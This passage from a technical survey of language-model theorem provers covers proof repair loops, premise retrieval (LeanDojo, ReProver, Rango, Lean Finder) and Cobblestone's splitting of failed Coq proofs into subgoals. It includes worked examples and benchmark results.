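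The agent could search the web, where solutions to past Putnam problems are easy to find, so it may sometimes have solved PutnamBench problems by translating a known solution into Lean. The small gain from the search tools suggests that this did not happen often.

### Choosing which attempt to repair

A revision can fix one error and introduce others, so a loop that always revises the latest script may move further from a proof. In *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving*, Liu, Yu and He (2026) designed a loop that keeps the best attempt so far.

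One system first tries a few of Lean's automatic tactics. If these fail, two models each write a proof. GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose model, can take the whole project file up to the theorem as input. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B is better at using Lean's tactics but accepts less context. If both proofs fail, the system attaches each error message to the line that caused it, and GPT-5-mini acts as a judge, selecting the attempt that looks easier to finish. Each later revision replaces the current best attempt only if the judge selects it over that attempt. After several rejections in a row, both models start again from the theorem.

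Liu, Yu and He tested the system on theorems from seven Lean projects. It proved 12.8 percentage points more than the average of its two models with 32 independent attempts each, and used 21.9% fewer model calls. Repair accounts for only part of that gain, because the new system alone could use the automatic tactics. Without those tactics, it proved 60.7% of the theorems, compared with 51.7% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 49.8% for GPT-5-mini, and needed about 21 calls per theorem. Part of the nine-point lead over the better model comes from using two models, since pooling their independent attempts also beat either one alone.

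Of the theorems that the full system proved, 28% needed only automatic tactics and 40% only the models' first attempts. Revisions accounted for another 30%. The judge rejected about half of all revisions, even in runs that ended in a proof. Its choices were only moderately useful. When Liu, Yu and He replaced them with random ones, the success rate fell from 59.3% to 57.2%. A version in which GPT-5-mini chose when to sample and when to repair did worse on all seven projects.

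### Is a repair worth more than a fresh attempt?

Every repair uses a model call that could have gone to a new attempt, so a fair comparison gives repair and new attempts the same budget. Thakur and colleagues made such a comparison for COPRA, as did First and colleagues for Baldur. Two papers from 2026 report newer results for Lean. *Fix, Not Just Resample* adds a repair step to a prover while keeping the number of candidate proofs the same. *Compile to Compress* gives the model Kimina-Prover-Preview-7B two attempts at each of 477 miniF2F problems and changes only how the system produces the second one.

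| Experiment | Budget | Fresh attempts | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and colleagues | 16 proofs | 34.8% | 36.3% |
| Thakur and colleagues | Up to 60 model calls | 16.0% | 26.6% |
| *Compile to Compress* | 2 proofs | 277 problems | 280 with help from Claude, 284 after training for repair |
| *Fix, Not Just Resample* | Same number of candidates | Baseline | 2.3 to 4.1 points higher |

Repair beats fresh attempts in every row, usually by a small margin. COPRA's lead is large, but COPRA received the goals after every tactic, while the fresh attempts were whole proofs, so its lead reflects step-by-step search as well as error messages. In Baldur, a repair model trained without the error message did no better than fresh sampling with the same compute, so the gain from repair depended on the message. Showing Baldur the text that preceded the theorem in its file helped more than repair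 did, raising the success rate with 16 samples from 34.8% to 40.9%.

With two corrections for each of 32 attempts, the larger Goedel-Prover-V2 model writes at most 96 proofs per problem and solves 90.4% of miniF2F. Without corrections, it solves 89.8% with 64 proofs and 90.5% with 128, so by this rough comparison a correction helps about as much as a new proof at this number of proofs. Corrections appear to help much more once additional sampling adds little. When Lin and colleagues gave the model a longer context and allowed up to five corrections per attempt, it solved 92.7% with 32 attempts, or at most 192 proofs. That is about one problem more than it solved with 8,192 uncorrected attempts.

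The strongest evidence against repair comes from loops that start from too few attempts. *Prover Agent* (2025) describes a system that writes initial proofs, picks the one with the fewest Lean errors and repairs it. With one or ten initial proofs, the system solved far fewer problems than fresh sampling, even after 100 repairs. With 50 or 100, it solved more. Fresh sampling stopped improving at around 80 proofs, and repair solved further problems after that point.

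A simple calculation shows how both results can arise. Suppose that half of a model's first scripts follow a workable plan. Of these, 5% are correct at once, and each repair of the others succeeds with probability 0.2. Scripts with a bad plan are beyond repair. With 32 model calls, the chances of finding a proof are then:

| Use of 32 calls | Chance of a proof |
|---|---|
| 32 fresh scripts | 56% |
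| One script and 31 repairs | 50% |
| Four scripts with seven repairs each | 87% |

A single long chain of repairs can succeed at most 50% of the time here, because half of these chains start from a bad plan. Fresh scripts avoid this limit but are rarely correct in every detail.

The best chain length depends on the problems. *OProver* (2026) varied the number of rounds per attempt while keeping the total budget fixed. On most benchmarks, results kept improving up to 16 rounds, the longest chain tested. On PutnamBench, about eight rounds worked best, probably because each chain was less likely to succeed there, so the system needed more of them. *Solving Formal Math Problems by Decomposition and Iterative Reflection* (2025) found that, with a total of 1,024 attempts, longer chains generally helped, and that the advantage over fresh sampling grew with the budget.

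How much feedback helps also depends on the model's ability. In AxProverBase, a strong model gained far more from a few dozen rounds of feedback than from a similar number of fresh attempts. *Multi-Dimensional Reference-Free Refinement for Autoformalization* (2026) studied a related task, translating mathematical statements from English into a formal language. Weaker models did better with many independent attempts and a selection step, while more capable models benefited from revising their own output.

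### Where the loop gets stuck

A model that sees only its latest attempt can repeat an error it made several rounds earlier. Requena and colleagues observed this in the simplest version of their agent, where each further round helped less. Their notes and COPRA's lists of failed tactics both address the problem. But each of COPRA's lists applies to only one proof state, so GPT-4 can make the same kind of mistake again after the goal changes.

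More feedback is not always better. One syntax error can trigger further error messages about code that would otherwise be fine, and a model may try to fix these instead of the original mistake. Long histories also cause problems. Liu, Zhou and colleagues found that once their agent's context became very long, it followed instructions much less reliably and had trouble sticking to a single goal.

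Failures that come from a bad plan are the hardest to repair, since each revision tends to preserve most of the previous script. Liu, Yu and He took ten failed proofs of one theorem and ran the repair loop five times from each, with up to 32 rounds per run. Starting from some proofs, the loop usually succeeded within a few rounds, but from others it almost never did. Across nine theorems, the number of rounds needed varied more between starting proofs than between repeated runs from the same one. On another theorem, four revisions in a row failed. The system then started again with a new proof, which was also wrong, but a single revision fixed it.

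Starting again does not help if every attempt gets stuck on the same difficult step. On Putnam problem A5, several runs of Numina-Lean-Agent got stuck on a lemma about alternating permutations. Liu, Zhou and colleagues suspected that the context had grown too long, so they gave the lemma to a separate agent with a fresh context. This agent prompted GPT-5.2 for a hint in ordinary language, tried to turn the hint into a Lean proof, and could repeat both steps until Lean accepted the result. Numina-Lean-Agent solved A5 after 34 hours.

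## Finding the right lemmas and similar proofs: LeanDojo and Rango

An error message can show that a lemma does not exist or does not fit the goal, but it seldom names a lemma that would work. The model has to remember one or look it up. PALM often failed because its search missed a premise that the proof needed.

A model best recalls widely used lemmas, whose names appear many times in its training data. It can't recall lemmas added after training, or most lemmas in a private or obscure software project. The prompt can't hold every lemma either. According to *Lean Finder V2* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), mathlib contains more than 400,000 theorems and definitions. At 30 tokens each, they would take up more than 12 million tokens. Many systems therefore use retrieval. They search the library or the project for material related to the current goal and put only the best results in the prompt.

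### What LeanDojo records

To train a retrieval system, researchers need to know which premises people used at each point in a proof. In 2023 this information was hard to get for Lean. *LeanDojo* (Yang, Swope and colleagues, 2023) released open-source tools that extract it.

One example in the LeanDojo paper is the theorem `gcd_self`, which states that the greatest common divisor of n and n is n. Lean computes `gcd` by Euclid's algorithm, where `gcd 0 y` is y and, for positive x, `gcd x y` is `gcd (y % x) x`. The operator `%` gives the remainder. For positive n, the proof is as follows.

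| Tactic | Goal afterwards |
|---|---|
| `unfold gcd` | `gcd (n % n) n = n` |
| `rewrite mod_self` | `gcd 0 n = n` |
| `apply gcd_zero_left` | None |

The source file contains only the left-hand column. LeanDojo runs the proof and records the goals before and after each tactic. It also records that `mod_self` is short for `nat.mod_self`, which file defines that theorem, and which files each file imports. Lean could not export the full names of premises, so Yang and colleagues modified Lean to export them. They used the modified version only to extract data, not to check new proofs.

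LeanDojo also lets a program work on a proof through two commands. `initialize` takes a theorem and returns its first goal. `run_tac` takes a set of goals and a tactic, and returns either the new goals or an error. An earlier tool, lean-gym, rejected 21.1% of correct human proofs because it set up a slightly different environment, in which a short name could refer to the wrong definition. LeanDojo inserts its code where the human proof stood, so short names keep their meaning, and it wrongly rejects only 1.4%.

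### How ReProver chooses premises

With this data, Yang and colleagues trained ReProver, a tactic-by-tactic prover that searches mathlib before each step. A neural network called an encoder turns the current goals s into a list of numbers, the vector f(s), and turns each premise p into a vector f(p). ReProver then ranks the premises by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

score(s, p) = f(s) · f(p) / (‖f(s)‖ ‖f(p)‖).

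The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The premise vectors do not depend on the goal, so ReProver computes them once in advance and encodes only the current goals at each step.

The encoder learns from human proofs. Training pushes a premise's score towards 1 if the human author used it at that point in the proof, and towards 0 otherwise. Early versions often found the right file but picked the wrong lemma from it, so Yang and colleagues took one of the three wrong premises in each training example from the same file as the right one.

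ReProver also considers only the premises that Lean allows a proof to use, which are those defined earlier in the same file or in imported files. This cuts the candidates from 130,262 to an average of 33,160.

A second network takes the goals and the highest-ranked premises as input and generates tactics. ReProver retrieves 100 premises, but only 10 to 15 fit in that input. The network proposes 64 tactics at each step, and a best-first search always extends the partial proof whose tactics have the highest combined probability. Both networks started from a general-purpose model with 299 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and were trained for five days on a single graphics processor.

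### Why novel premises make a harder test

Yang and colleagues took 98,734 theorems from mathlib and held back 2,000 for testing. They divided the theorems in two ways and trained a separate version of ReProver for each.

Researchers usually choose test theorems at random. But mathlib often states several variants of a fact in a row, so a model can prove some test theorems by copying proofs from the training set. For instance, two neighbouring lemmas about quaternions have the same proof, `rw [conj_mul, conj_conj]`. An alternative split requires every test proof to use at least one premise that no training proof uses. The quaternion lemmas use the same premises, so if one is in the training set, the other can't be in the test set.

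The results below include BM25, an older search method that matches words and needs no training.

| Measure | System | Random split | Novel premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed premises among the first ten results | BM25 | 17.2% | 15.5% |
| | ReProver, searching all premises | 36.2% | 23.1% |
| | ReProver | 38.4% | 27.6% |
| Theorems proved in ten minutes | GPT-4, proposing tactics | 29.0% | 7.4% |
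| | ReProver without retrieval | 47.6% | 23.2% |
| | ReProver | 51.2% | 26.3% |

Retrieval adds 3.6 percentage points to ReProver's success rate on the random split and 3.1 on the novel-premises split. The choice of test theorems matters far more than retrieval, since the success rate roughly halves when ReProver can no longer rely on near-copies of training proofs. Retrieval recovers little of this loss, partly because the retriever finds fewer of the needed premises when it was not trained on goals that use the new ones.

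The version without retrieval still proves 23.2% of theorems whose human proofs use a premise that no training proof used. Some of these theorems probably have another proof, such as one that relies on Lean's automatic tactics. Mathlib's naming conventions also make some premise names easy to guess.

Sometimes a proof needs only the right premise. On ProofNet, a set of exercises from undergraduate textbooks, ReProver proved three theorems that the version without retrieval could not. One of them states that the nonzero elements of a finite field multiply to −1. Mathlib already contained this fact as `finite_field.prod_univ_units_id_eq_neg_one`, so the proof only had to cite it.

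### Rango: earlier proofs as well as lemmas

In a software project, the proof of a similar theorem often shows how to use a lemma, which the lemma's statement does not. The similar proof may also suggest the overall structure of the new one. Thompson and colleagues built Rango on this observation. Before each tactic, Rango searches the current Coq project for lemmas and completed proofs, in the same file and in the files that file depends on.

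To rank the proofs, Rango compares states. A state consists of the goals and assumptions at one point in a proof. If s is the current state, the relevance of an earlier proof P is

relevance(P) = max similarity(s, sᵢ), taken over all states sᵢ in P.

Rango scores each proof by its most similar state, so a long proof can rank first even if only one of its states resembles the current one. The ranking also changes as the current proof advances, so Rango may imitate one proof at the start and another at the end.

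Rango measures the similarity between states with BM25, treating identifiers, such as the names of functions and assumptions, as words. Two states score highly if they share many identifiers, and identifiers that are rare in the project count for more. For lemmas, Rango uses TF-IDF, a related method that also gives rare words more weight. Both are sparse retrieval methods, which compare word counts, while ReProver uses dense retrieval, which compares vectors from a neural network.

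Retrieved proofs take up to 1,024 tokens of the prompt, and lemmas take up to 512. The rest holds the theorem, the proof script so far and the current proof state. Thompson and colleagues used DeepSeek-Coder, a coding model with 1.3 billion parameters, and trained it further on Coq proofs. They ran the same searches during training, so the model learned to use the retrieved proofs and lemmas.

### A proof from CompCert

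Thompson and colleagues illustrate this with `memval_inject_compose`, a lemma from the verified compiler CompCert. When CompCert rearranges a program's memory, a mapping relates the old contents to the new. The lemma is that if one such mapping, f, relates v1 to v2 and another, g, relates v2 to v3, then the combined mapping relates v1 to v3.

For the first steps, Rango retrieves the proof of `val_inject_compose`, which states the same thing for ordinary values instead of memory contents. That proof begins by taking both assumptions apart with the tactic `inv`, which considers every way in which an assumption could hold. It would fail here if copied in full, because its later lines deal with details of ordinary values. Rango follows only the opening and writes `intros. inv H; inv H0; econstructor.`

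The state has now changed, and Rango retrieves a different proof, that of `memval_inject_incr`. This one also concerns memory contents, and it finishes by applying the corresponding lemma about ordinary values, `val_inject_incr`. The lemma search meanwhile returns `val_inject_compose`, so Rango can use it in the same way:

```
Proof.
  intros. inv H; inv H0; econstructor. auto.
  eapply val_inject_compose; eauto.
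Qed.
```

Rango uses `val_inject_compose` twice, first as a proof to imitate and then as a lemma to apply. Tactician and Proverbot9001, two earlier Coq provers, fail to prove this theorem.

### Restarting after an error

Rango does not repair mistakes. Its method, called rollout search, starts again from the theorem after every error, for up to ten minutes.

This wastes little work when proofs are short. If every sampled tactic has an 80% chance of being right, a proof of four tactics succeeds in 41% of attempts, and a proof of 20 tactics in about 1%. Rango's results fit this pattern, since the best predictor of failure that Thompson and colleagues found was the length of the human proof.

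Another experiment replaced rollout search with a best-first search that considers four tactics at each step. On a random sample of 500 theorems, rollout search proved 150. Best-first search proved 142 when it took the model's most probable tactics and 125 when it sampled them at random. Rollout search is simpler and did no worse, but the gap of eight theorems is too small to establish that it is better.

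### Rango's results on CoqStoq

Thompson and colleagues compared Rango with three provers, but not always on the same theorems. Graph2Tac runs only on an older version of Coq, and its developers had trained it on most of the test projects, which left 496 theorems from three projects for a fair comparison.

| Test theorems | Rango | Other provers |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,396 in CoqStoq's test set | 32.0% | Tactician 24.8%, Proverbot9001 19.3% |
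| 496 from three projects | 55.6% | Graph2Tac 53.4% |
| 1,171 from two newer projects | 30.1% | Tactician 28.3%, Proverbot9001 18.5% |

Rango proves 29% more theorems than Tactician on the full test set and 66% more than Proverbot9001. It proves 11 more than Graph2Tac, but the two ran on different versions of the projects, so they are roughly level. Rango also had a graphics processor, while Tactician and Proverbot9001 ran on the ordinary processors they were designed for.

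DeepSeek-Coder may have seen the CoqStoq projects in training, since they come from public GitHub repositories. To check, Thompson and colleagues added the two newer projects, which appeared only after the model's training data ended. On these, Rango's lead over Tactician shrinks from 29% to 6%. The more likely explanation is that Tactician is well suited to these two projects. If memorised proofs were the cause, Rango's lead over Proverbot9001 should have shrunk too, but it is still 62%. Like Rango, Tactician finds similar states in earlier proofs, but it reuses their tactics directly, without a language model.

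These are results for a small model from before 2025. RAIN, with a model from 2026, proved about 90% of a small CoqStoq sample.

### How much the retrieved proofs add

To measure the effect of retrieval, Thompson and colleagues trained versions of Rango without one or both of its searches and ran them on the 500-theorem sample.

| Retrieved material | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Proofs and lemmas | 150 |
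| Proofs only | 145 |
| Lemmas only | 102 |
| Nothing | 93 |

Adding retrieved proofs raises the number of theorems proved from 102 to 150, an increase of 47%. Adding lemmas as well contributes only five more, which could be chance. The lemma search may look weak partly because the retrieved proofs also mention lemmas and show how they are used.

Retrieval can make up for not having trained on a project. On another sample of 500 theorems, the version of Rango without retrieval proved 89. It proved 127 after Thompson and colleagues retrained it on data that included other files from the test projects. Rango with retrieval proved 160 without training on those files.

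The search method seems to matter less than having some nearby proofs in the prompt. Thompson and colleagues tested a version called Rango-PRE, which skips the search and shows the model the lines just before the theorem. It proved 31.3% of CoqStoq, and Rango proved 32.0%. The 47% gain therefore comes from seeing any related proofs, most of which are nearby in the same file. Baldur had earlier shown a similar benefit when First and colleagues gave it the text before each theorem.

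Searching the whole project still sometimes helps. For a CompCert theorem about swapping the two sides of a comparison, Rango found the lemma `Int.swap_cmpu` in another file, although nothing earlier in the theorem's own file used it. A hybrid that alternates between Rango and Rango-PRE proved 33.5% of theorems, more than either alone.

A poor search loses nearly all the benefit. When Thompson and colleagues replaced BM25 with vectors from CodeBert, a neural network trained on program code, Rango's success rate fell to 22.0%. In ReProver's experiments, by contrast, dense retrieval did far better than BM25. Training probably explains the difference. Human proofs show which premise the author used, so Yang and colleagues could train their encoder on that choice. But nothing in the data shows which earlier proof would have been the most helpful, so Thompson and colleagues had to use CodeBert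 without further training.

### Search engines for people and agents

ReProver and Rango search automatically before every tactic. In most recent systems, the model decides when to search and writes its own query. Loogle, one of the tools these systems use, matches names and patterns in Lean's formal statements, so the user needs some idea of what the lemma looks like. *A Semantic Search Engine for Mathlib4* (Gao, Ju and colleagues, 2024) introduced LeanSearch, which accepts queries in ordinary language.

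Such engines usually have a language model describe every theorem in English, then use dense retrieval to match the query to these descriptions. The descriptions are more complete than most questions people ask. For *Lean Finder*, Lu, Emond and colleagues (2025) therefore collected 693 real questions from Lean's discussion forum and GitHub, sorted them by purpose, and had GPT-4o write 582,102 artificial questions in the same styles. They trained their engine on these and other kinds of query, then refined it with users' votes. Given an English description of a theorem, Lean Finder ranked the right theorem first 64.2% of the time, compared with 49.2% for LeanSearch. But when they connected it to existing provers, success rates mostly stayed the same, with modest gains on some benchmarks.

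Real queries are also very short. Lu, Liu and colleagues found that people and coding agents typically use about 15 tokens, whereas the English descriptions have a median of 82. For their new version of Lean Finder, they trained a model to write short queries that the search engine answers badly, then trained the engine on those queries. A second model checked that each query still described its theorem, since nonsense would otherwise have counted as a hard query. On short queries written by people, the new engine has the right theorem in its first ten results 89.3% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the next best engine, LeanSearch v2.

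Finding all the premises for a whole proof is much harder than finding one theorem from its description. *LeanSearch v2* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of proving that (xᵖ − 1)/(x − 1) is an irreducible polynomial when p is prime. The shortest Lean proof uses three lemmas from different parts of mathlib. Two of them are about cyclotomic polynomials, which the problem does not mention, so someone has to think of the proof before knowing what to search for.

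LeanSearch v2 has a mode for finding the lemmas a whole proof needs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 outlines a proof in ordinary language and writes a search query for each step. Another model discards irrelevant results. If the library does not support the outline, Claude revises it, up to three times. Gao, Sun and colleagues tested this on 69 theorems recently added to mathlib, counting interchangeable lemmas as one group. The first ten results covered 46.1% of the needed groups on average, and everything needed for a complete proof for 30.4% of the theorems. ReProver's retriever covered 5.5% of the groups, but Yang and colleagues had trained it to find premises for the next tactic, not for a whole proof.

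### What search adds for current models

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 test whether a search tool leads to more proofs. Gao, Sun and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to eight rounds of repair on FATE-H, a set of 100 graduate-level algebra problems. *LeanCat* (2025) tested a Gemini 3 Pro agent on theorems in category theory. Lu, Liu and colleagues ran Claude Code with the newer Claude Sonnet 5 on FATE-H, three times with each search engine. In *AutoformBench* (2026), Arnal, Rammal and colleagues tested two models, with and without Loogle, on 72 theorems from advanced mathematics texts.

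| Model and task | Without the search tool | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, FATE-H | 4% | 20% with LeanSearch v2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, medium LeanCat problems | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, FATE-H | 34.0% | 39.3% with the new Lean Finder |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, AutoformBench sample | 35 of 72 | 36 to 38 of 72 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AutoformBench sample | 44 of 72 | 43 or 44 of 72 |

The gains are large in the first two rows and small or absent in the others. Newer models have memorised more of mathlib, which may explain part of this. The baselines also differ. Without the search tool, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could not look anything up, whereas the models in the last three rows could still search files for text. In those rows, the experiment therefore compares a specialised search engine with plain text search.

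A specialised engine can even lower the success rate. Claude Sonnet 5 proved 27.3% of FATE-H with LeanExplore, another semantic search engine, and 30.7% with the original Lean Finder, but 34.0% with neither. Lu, Liu and colleagues suggest that calling the tool and reading its results uses up part of a fixed budget, which helps only if the results are good enough. Similarly, the agent in *WybeCoder* (2026), a system that writes programs together with Lean proofs of their correctness, could call Loogle and LeanExplore, but this increased the computation without raising the success rate.

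Feedback from Lean is far harder to replace. When Arnal and colleagues removed both tools for running Lean code but kept Loogle and file search, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 4 of the 72 problems and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 1.

Their benchmark probably understates the value of search, because they deliberately chose theorems that need supporting results missing from mathlib, which search can't find. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model they tested, solved 281 of the full set of 341 problems, and in 92.9% of these solutions it used auxiliary lemmas that it had stated and proved itself.

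## Splitting a failed proof into subgoals: Cobblestone

If the library has no lemma that closes a goal, a prover has to break the goal into smaller ones. A rejected proof may already contain a good way to split it. Suppose a model starts an induction, proves the base case and gets the inductive step wrong. Coq rejects the script, but the induction may be the right idea, and the base case needs no more work. Sampling a new proof discards both, and a repair loop may lose them when the model rewrites the script. Cobblestone, a Coq system by Kasibatla and colleagues, keeps both and works only on the inductive step.

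### From a rejected script to open subgoals

Cobblestone starts with the theorem as its goal and proceeds as follows:

1. It calls CoqHammer on the goal and stops if CoqHammer proves it.
2. Otherwise it asks a language model for four complete proofs, one from each of its four prompt variants.
3. Coq runs the four scripts. If one is valid, the goal is proved.
4. If all four fail, Cobblestone runs each of them in fail-safe mode, which replaces the broken parts with `admit` so that Coq can check the rest.
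5. Every `admit` marks an open subgoal. Cobblestone applies the whole procedure to each one, and also lets CoqHammer try to finish the subproof from the point where it broke off.
6. When one of the four scripts has no open subgoals left, Cobblestone assembles the pieces into a single proof.

If none of the scripts splits the goal, Cobblestone tries the same goal again. It samples at most 20 proofs, in batches of four, and goes at most five levels deep.

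Fail-safe mode relies on bullets. A script consists of some opening tactics and then one subproof per bullet, and a subproof may contain further bullets. The algorithm follows this structure:

```
check(opening, subproofs):
    for each tactic in the opening:
        run the tactic in Coq
        if it fails:
            replace it and everything after it with admit
            mark this part as unfinished
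            stop
    mark the opening as correct
    for each subproof:
        check(its opening, its subproofs)
```

An error in one subproof therefore doesn't affect the others. An error in the opening is more serious because all the subproofs depend on it, but Cobblestone can sometimes save part of the opening. Suppose it reads `intros. destruct a. apply nonexistent.` and the last tactic fails. `destruct a` has already split the goal, so Cobblestone keeps the opening up to and including that tactic and adds a bullet with an `admit` for each subgoal. If the model writes more or fewer bullets than there are subgoals, Cobblestone deletes the extra ones or adds the missing ones.

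Many scripts have no such structure. In one experiment, Kasibatla and colleagues found bulleted subproofs in only 43% of the proofs GPT-4 wrote.

### One proof from two faulty scripts

The theorem `in_adj_exists` comes from the verified graph-colouring algorithm behind Wigderson100. That project represents a graph `g` as a table listing each node's neighbours. `M.find j g` looks up node `j` and returns `Some v` if the table has an entry `v` for it, and `None` otherwise. `adj g j` returns the set of `j`'s neighbours, which is empty if `j` has no entry.

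The theorem assumes `S.In i (adj g j)`, which means that i belongs to the set of j's neighbours. It concludes that the table has an entry v for j and that i belongs to v. CoqHammer fails to prove this. One of GPT-4's scripts is:

```
intros g i j H. exists (adj g j). split.
- reflexivity.
- contradiction.
```

The script correctly uses `adj g j` as the set v, and `split` separates the two claims about v. Both subproofs fail, so fail-safe mode replaces each with `admit`, which leaves two subgoals.

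The second subgoal, `S.In i (adj g j)`, is identical to the assumption H. GPT-4's only mistake was choosing the wrong tactic, and CoqHammer proves the subgoal immediately.

The first one, `M.find j g = Some (adj g j)`, takes more work. It holds because `adj g j` would be empty if j had no entry, and then i could not belong to it. CoqHammer fails here too, so Cobblestone asks GPT-4 for new proofs of this subgoal alone. One of them is `unfold adj, M.find in *. rewrite H. reflexivity.` Coq accepts `unfold`, which inserts the definitions, but `rewrite H` fails because H is not an equation. Cobblestone keeps the `unfold` and calls CoqHammer on what remains, this time successfully. The assembled proof is:

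```
intros g i j H. exists (adj g j). split.
- unfold adj, M.find in *. hammer.
- hammer.
```

PALM would probably have failed starting from the same first script. When CoqHammer cannot prove one of the two subgoals, PALM backtracks and removes `split`, so CoqHammer then has to prove a larger goal that still contains the difficult part.

### Why proving the subgoals is enough

When Coq runs `split` on a goal of the form A ∧ B, it builds a proof of A ∧ B with two gaps, one for the proof of A and one for the proof of B. Filling both gaps completes the proof. Every tactic that Coq accepts works this way, so nobody has to show separately that Cobblestone's subgoals imply the theorem. If a model instead lists lemmas that it expects to be useful, they may all be true and still not be enough to prove the theorem.

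However, the subgoals may not be provable. In PALM's proof of `sqr_le`, Coq accepted `apply Z.eq_le_incl` even though the tactic turned a true inequality into a false equation. Fail-safe mode would mark such a tactic as correct because it runs without an error.

A bad induction can cause the same trouble. *On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from CompCert about a list of data items laid out in memory from position `pos`. The theorem is that two lists laid out one after the other are correctly aligned exactly when the first is aligned from `pos` and the second from the point where the first ends. If a script fixes `pos` and then starts an induction on the first list, the induction hypothesis covers only that position, but the inductive step needs it for the position after the first item. Starting the induction before fixing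 `pos` avoids the problem.

Sun and colleagues' prover has the model review risky tactics, such as `induction` and `apply`, after Coq has accepted them. If the model judges one to be a mistake, the prover goes back and records the reason. With the same number of model calls, it proved about 23% more CoqStoq theorems than the best earlier language-model agent. The prover also uses a proof plan to retrieve lemmas, so the review accounts for only part of this gain.

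Similar methods exist for Lean. The system in *APOLLO* (2025) tries to fix each failing block and replaces it with `sorry` if it can't, until the whole file compiles. The system in *MechMath* (2026) allows several rounds of repair before it inserts any `sorry`, then extracts each gap as a new subgoal. If a subgoal loses part of its original context during extraction, its proof may no longer fit into the larger one. *MechMath* also warns that subgoals from a flawed approach can send the system into endless cycles.

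RAIN uses temporary `admit`s only to collect error messages. It skips a broken branch so that Coq can report up to two later errors, then shows the model all the errors together. Zhou and colleagues compared RAIN with and without this feature and found that it reduced cost by 7% and running time by 11% but did not increase the number of theorems proved.

### Results with GPT-4

Kasibatla and colleagues tested Cobblestone, PALM and CoqHammer on the same four sets of 100 theorems. For Cobblestone, they used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021. Only one of the sets, CoqGym100, comes from projects that were public before then.

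A single PALM run used about 3,700 tokens per theorem on CoqGym100, compared with 59,000 for Cobblestone. Kasibatla and colleagues therefore also ran PALM 15 times per theorem, which brought its token use close to Cobblestone's. Rango could not run on the older Coq versions that two of the sets require.

| System | CoqGym100 | Wigderson100 | PnVRocqLib100 | BB5100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobblestone | 48% | 38% | 44% | 43% |
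| PALM, 15 runs | 52% | 30% | 35% | 41% |
| Rango | – | – | 30% | 43% |
| Proved by Cobblestone or PALM | 61% | 42% | 50% | 52% |
| Proved by Cobblestone or Rango | – | – | 47% | 54% |

Cobblestone proves 173 of the 400 theorems and PALM proves 158. Both prove 126 of the same theorems, so Cobblestone alone proves 47 and PALM alone proves 32. If the two systems were equally good, a gap this large or larger would occur by chance about one time in nine. Together they prove 205, which is much stronger evidence that they prove different theorems.

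Cobblestone does much better than Rango on PnVRocqLib100, where Rango proves only three theorems that Cobblestone misses. On BB5100 they tie, and each proves 11 theorems that the other misses. Rango uses a much smaller model and does not call CoqHammer, so these results do not show whether splitting a failed proof works better than retrieving similar proofs.

Older tools without a language model remain competitive on one set. CoqHammer, Proverbot9001 and Tactician together prove 41% of BB5100, close to Cobblestone's 43%.

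A Cobblestone run costs $1.25 and takes 14.7 minutes on average. Successful runs on CoqGym100 average only 23 cents and two and a half minutes, so more than 90% of the money spent on that benchmark goes to theorems that Cobblestone fails to prove.

### Most of the gain comes from CoqHammer

To find out which parts of the method matter, Kasibatla and colleagues compared Cobblestone with simpler combinations of GPT-4 and CoqHammer on two of the sets. All but one of the GPT-4 systems below could use up to 20 samples per theorem.

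| System | CoqGym100 | Wigderson100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, whole proofs only | 25% | 19% |
| Cobblestone without CoqHammer | 25% | 16% |
| GPT-4, plus one CoqHammer call on the theorem | 37% | 31% |
| Cobblestone without CoqHammer, plus one call on the theorem | 38% | 30% |
| GPT-4 choosing single tactics, with CoqHammer at every step | 40% | 33% |
| Cobblestone, first four samples only | 44% | 31% |
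| Cobblestone | 48% | 38% |

Without CoqHammer, splitting failed proofs is no better than asking GPT-4 for more whole proofs. Adding one CoqHammer call on the theorem raises both methods' success rates by about the same amount. Cobblestone does better only when CoqHammer can work on the subgoals, which adds another ten points on CoqGym100 and eight on Wigderson100. In this experiment, splitting therefore helped mainly by giving CoqHammer goals it could prove.

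Repeated splitting accounts for few of Cobblestone's proofs. Cobblestone finds 44 of its 48 proofs on CoqGym100 within the first four samples, and 31 of its 38 on Wigderson100. Up to that point, it works much like PALM, using CoqHammer to fill the gaps in a single batch of scripts. The proof of `in_adj_exists` is therefore not typical, because it needed a second batch. The other four proofs on CoqGym100 and seven on Wigderson100 may not all come from repeated splitting either, since Cobblestone uses some of its later samples on the original theorem when no script has split it.

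Kasibatla and colleagues suggest that recursion adds less on CoqGym100 because GPT-4 may have seen those proofs in training, which would have made its first scripts nearly right.

Cobblestone's lead over simpler methods also depends on the model. With GPT-4, it proved 11 more theorems on CoqGym100 and seven more on Wigderson100 than a baseline combining whole-proof generation with one CoqHammer call. The gains were eight and one with Claude 3 Opus, and two and five with GPT-3.5.

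Another baseline cut each failed script at its first error and had GPT-4 continue from there. It was a poor alternative to splitting, proving 31% of CoqGym100 and 21% of Wigderson100 while using far more tokens than Cobblestone. The baseline kept every tactic before the error, but valid tactics may not lead to a complete proof.

### Supplying the right lemmas and the right split

Cobblestone can fail because it lacks a lemma, because it splits the goal badly, or because it cannot prove the pieces. Kasibatla and colleagues tested the first two explanations by giving it information from the human proof. One version received the lemmas that the human proof uses, and another also received the opening tactics that split the theorem into subgoals.

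| Information from the human proof | CoqGym100 | Wigderson100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 38% |
| Lemmas | 50% | 43% |
| Lemmas and the first split | 47% | 52% |
| Proved by at least one version | 58% | 55% |

On Wigderson100, giving Cobblestone the lemmas raises the share of theorems it proves by five percentage points, and also giving it the human author's split of the proof adds another nine. Neither makes much difference on CoqGym100. There, the two versions without the human author's split proved 11 theorems that the version with it missed, so a human's split is not always the best one for CoqHammer and GPT-4.

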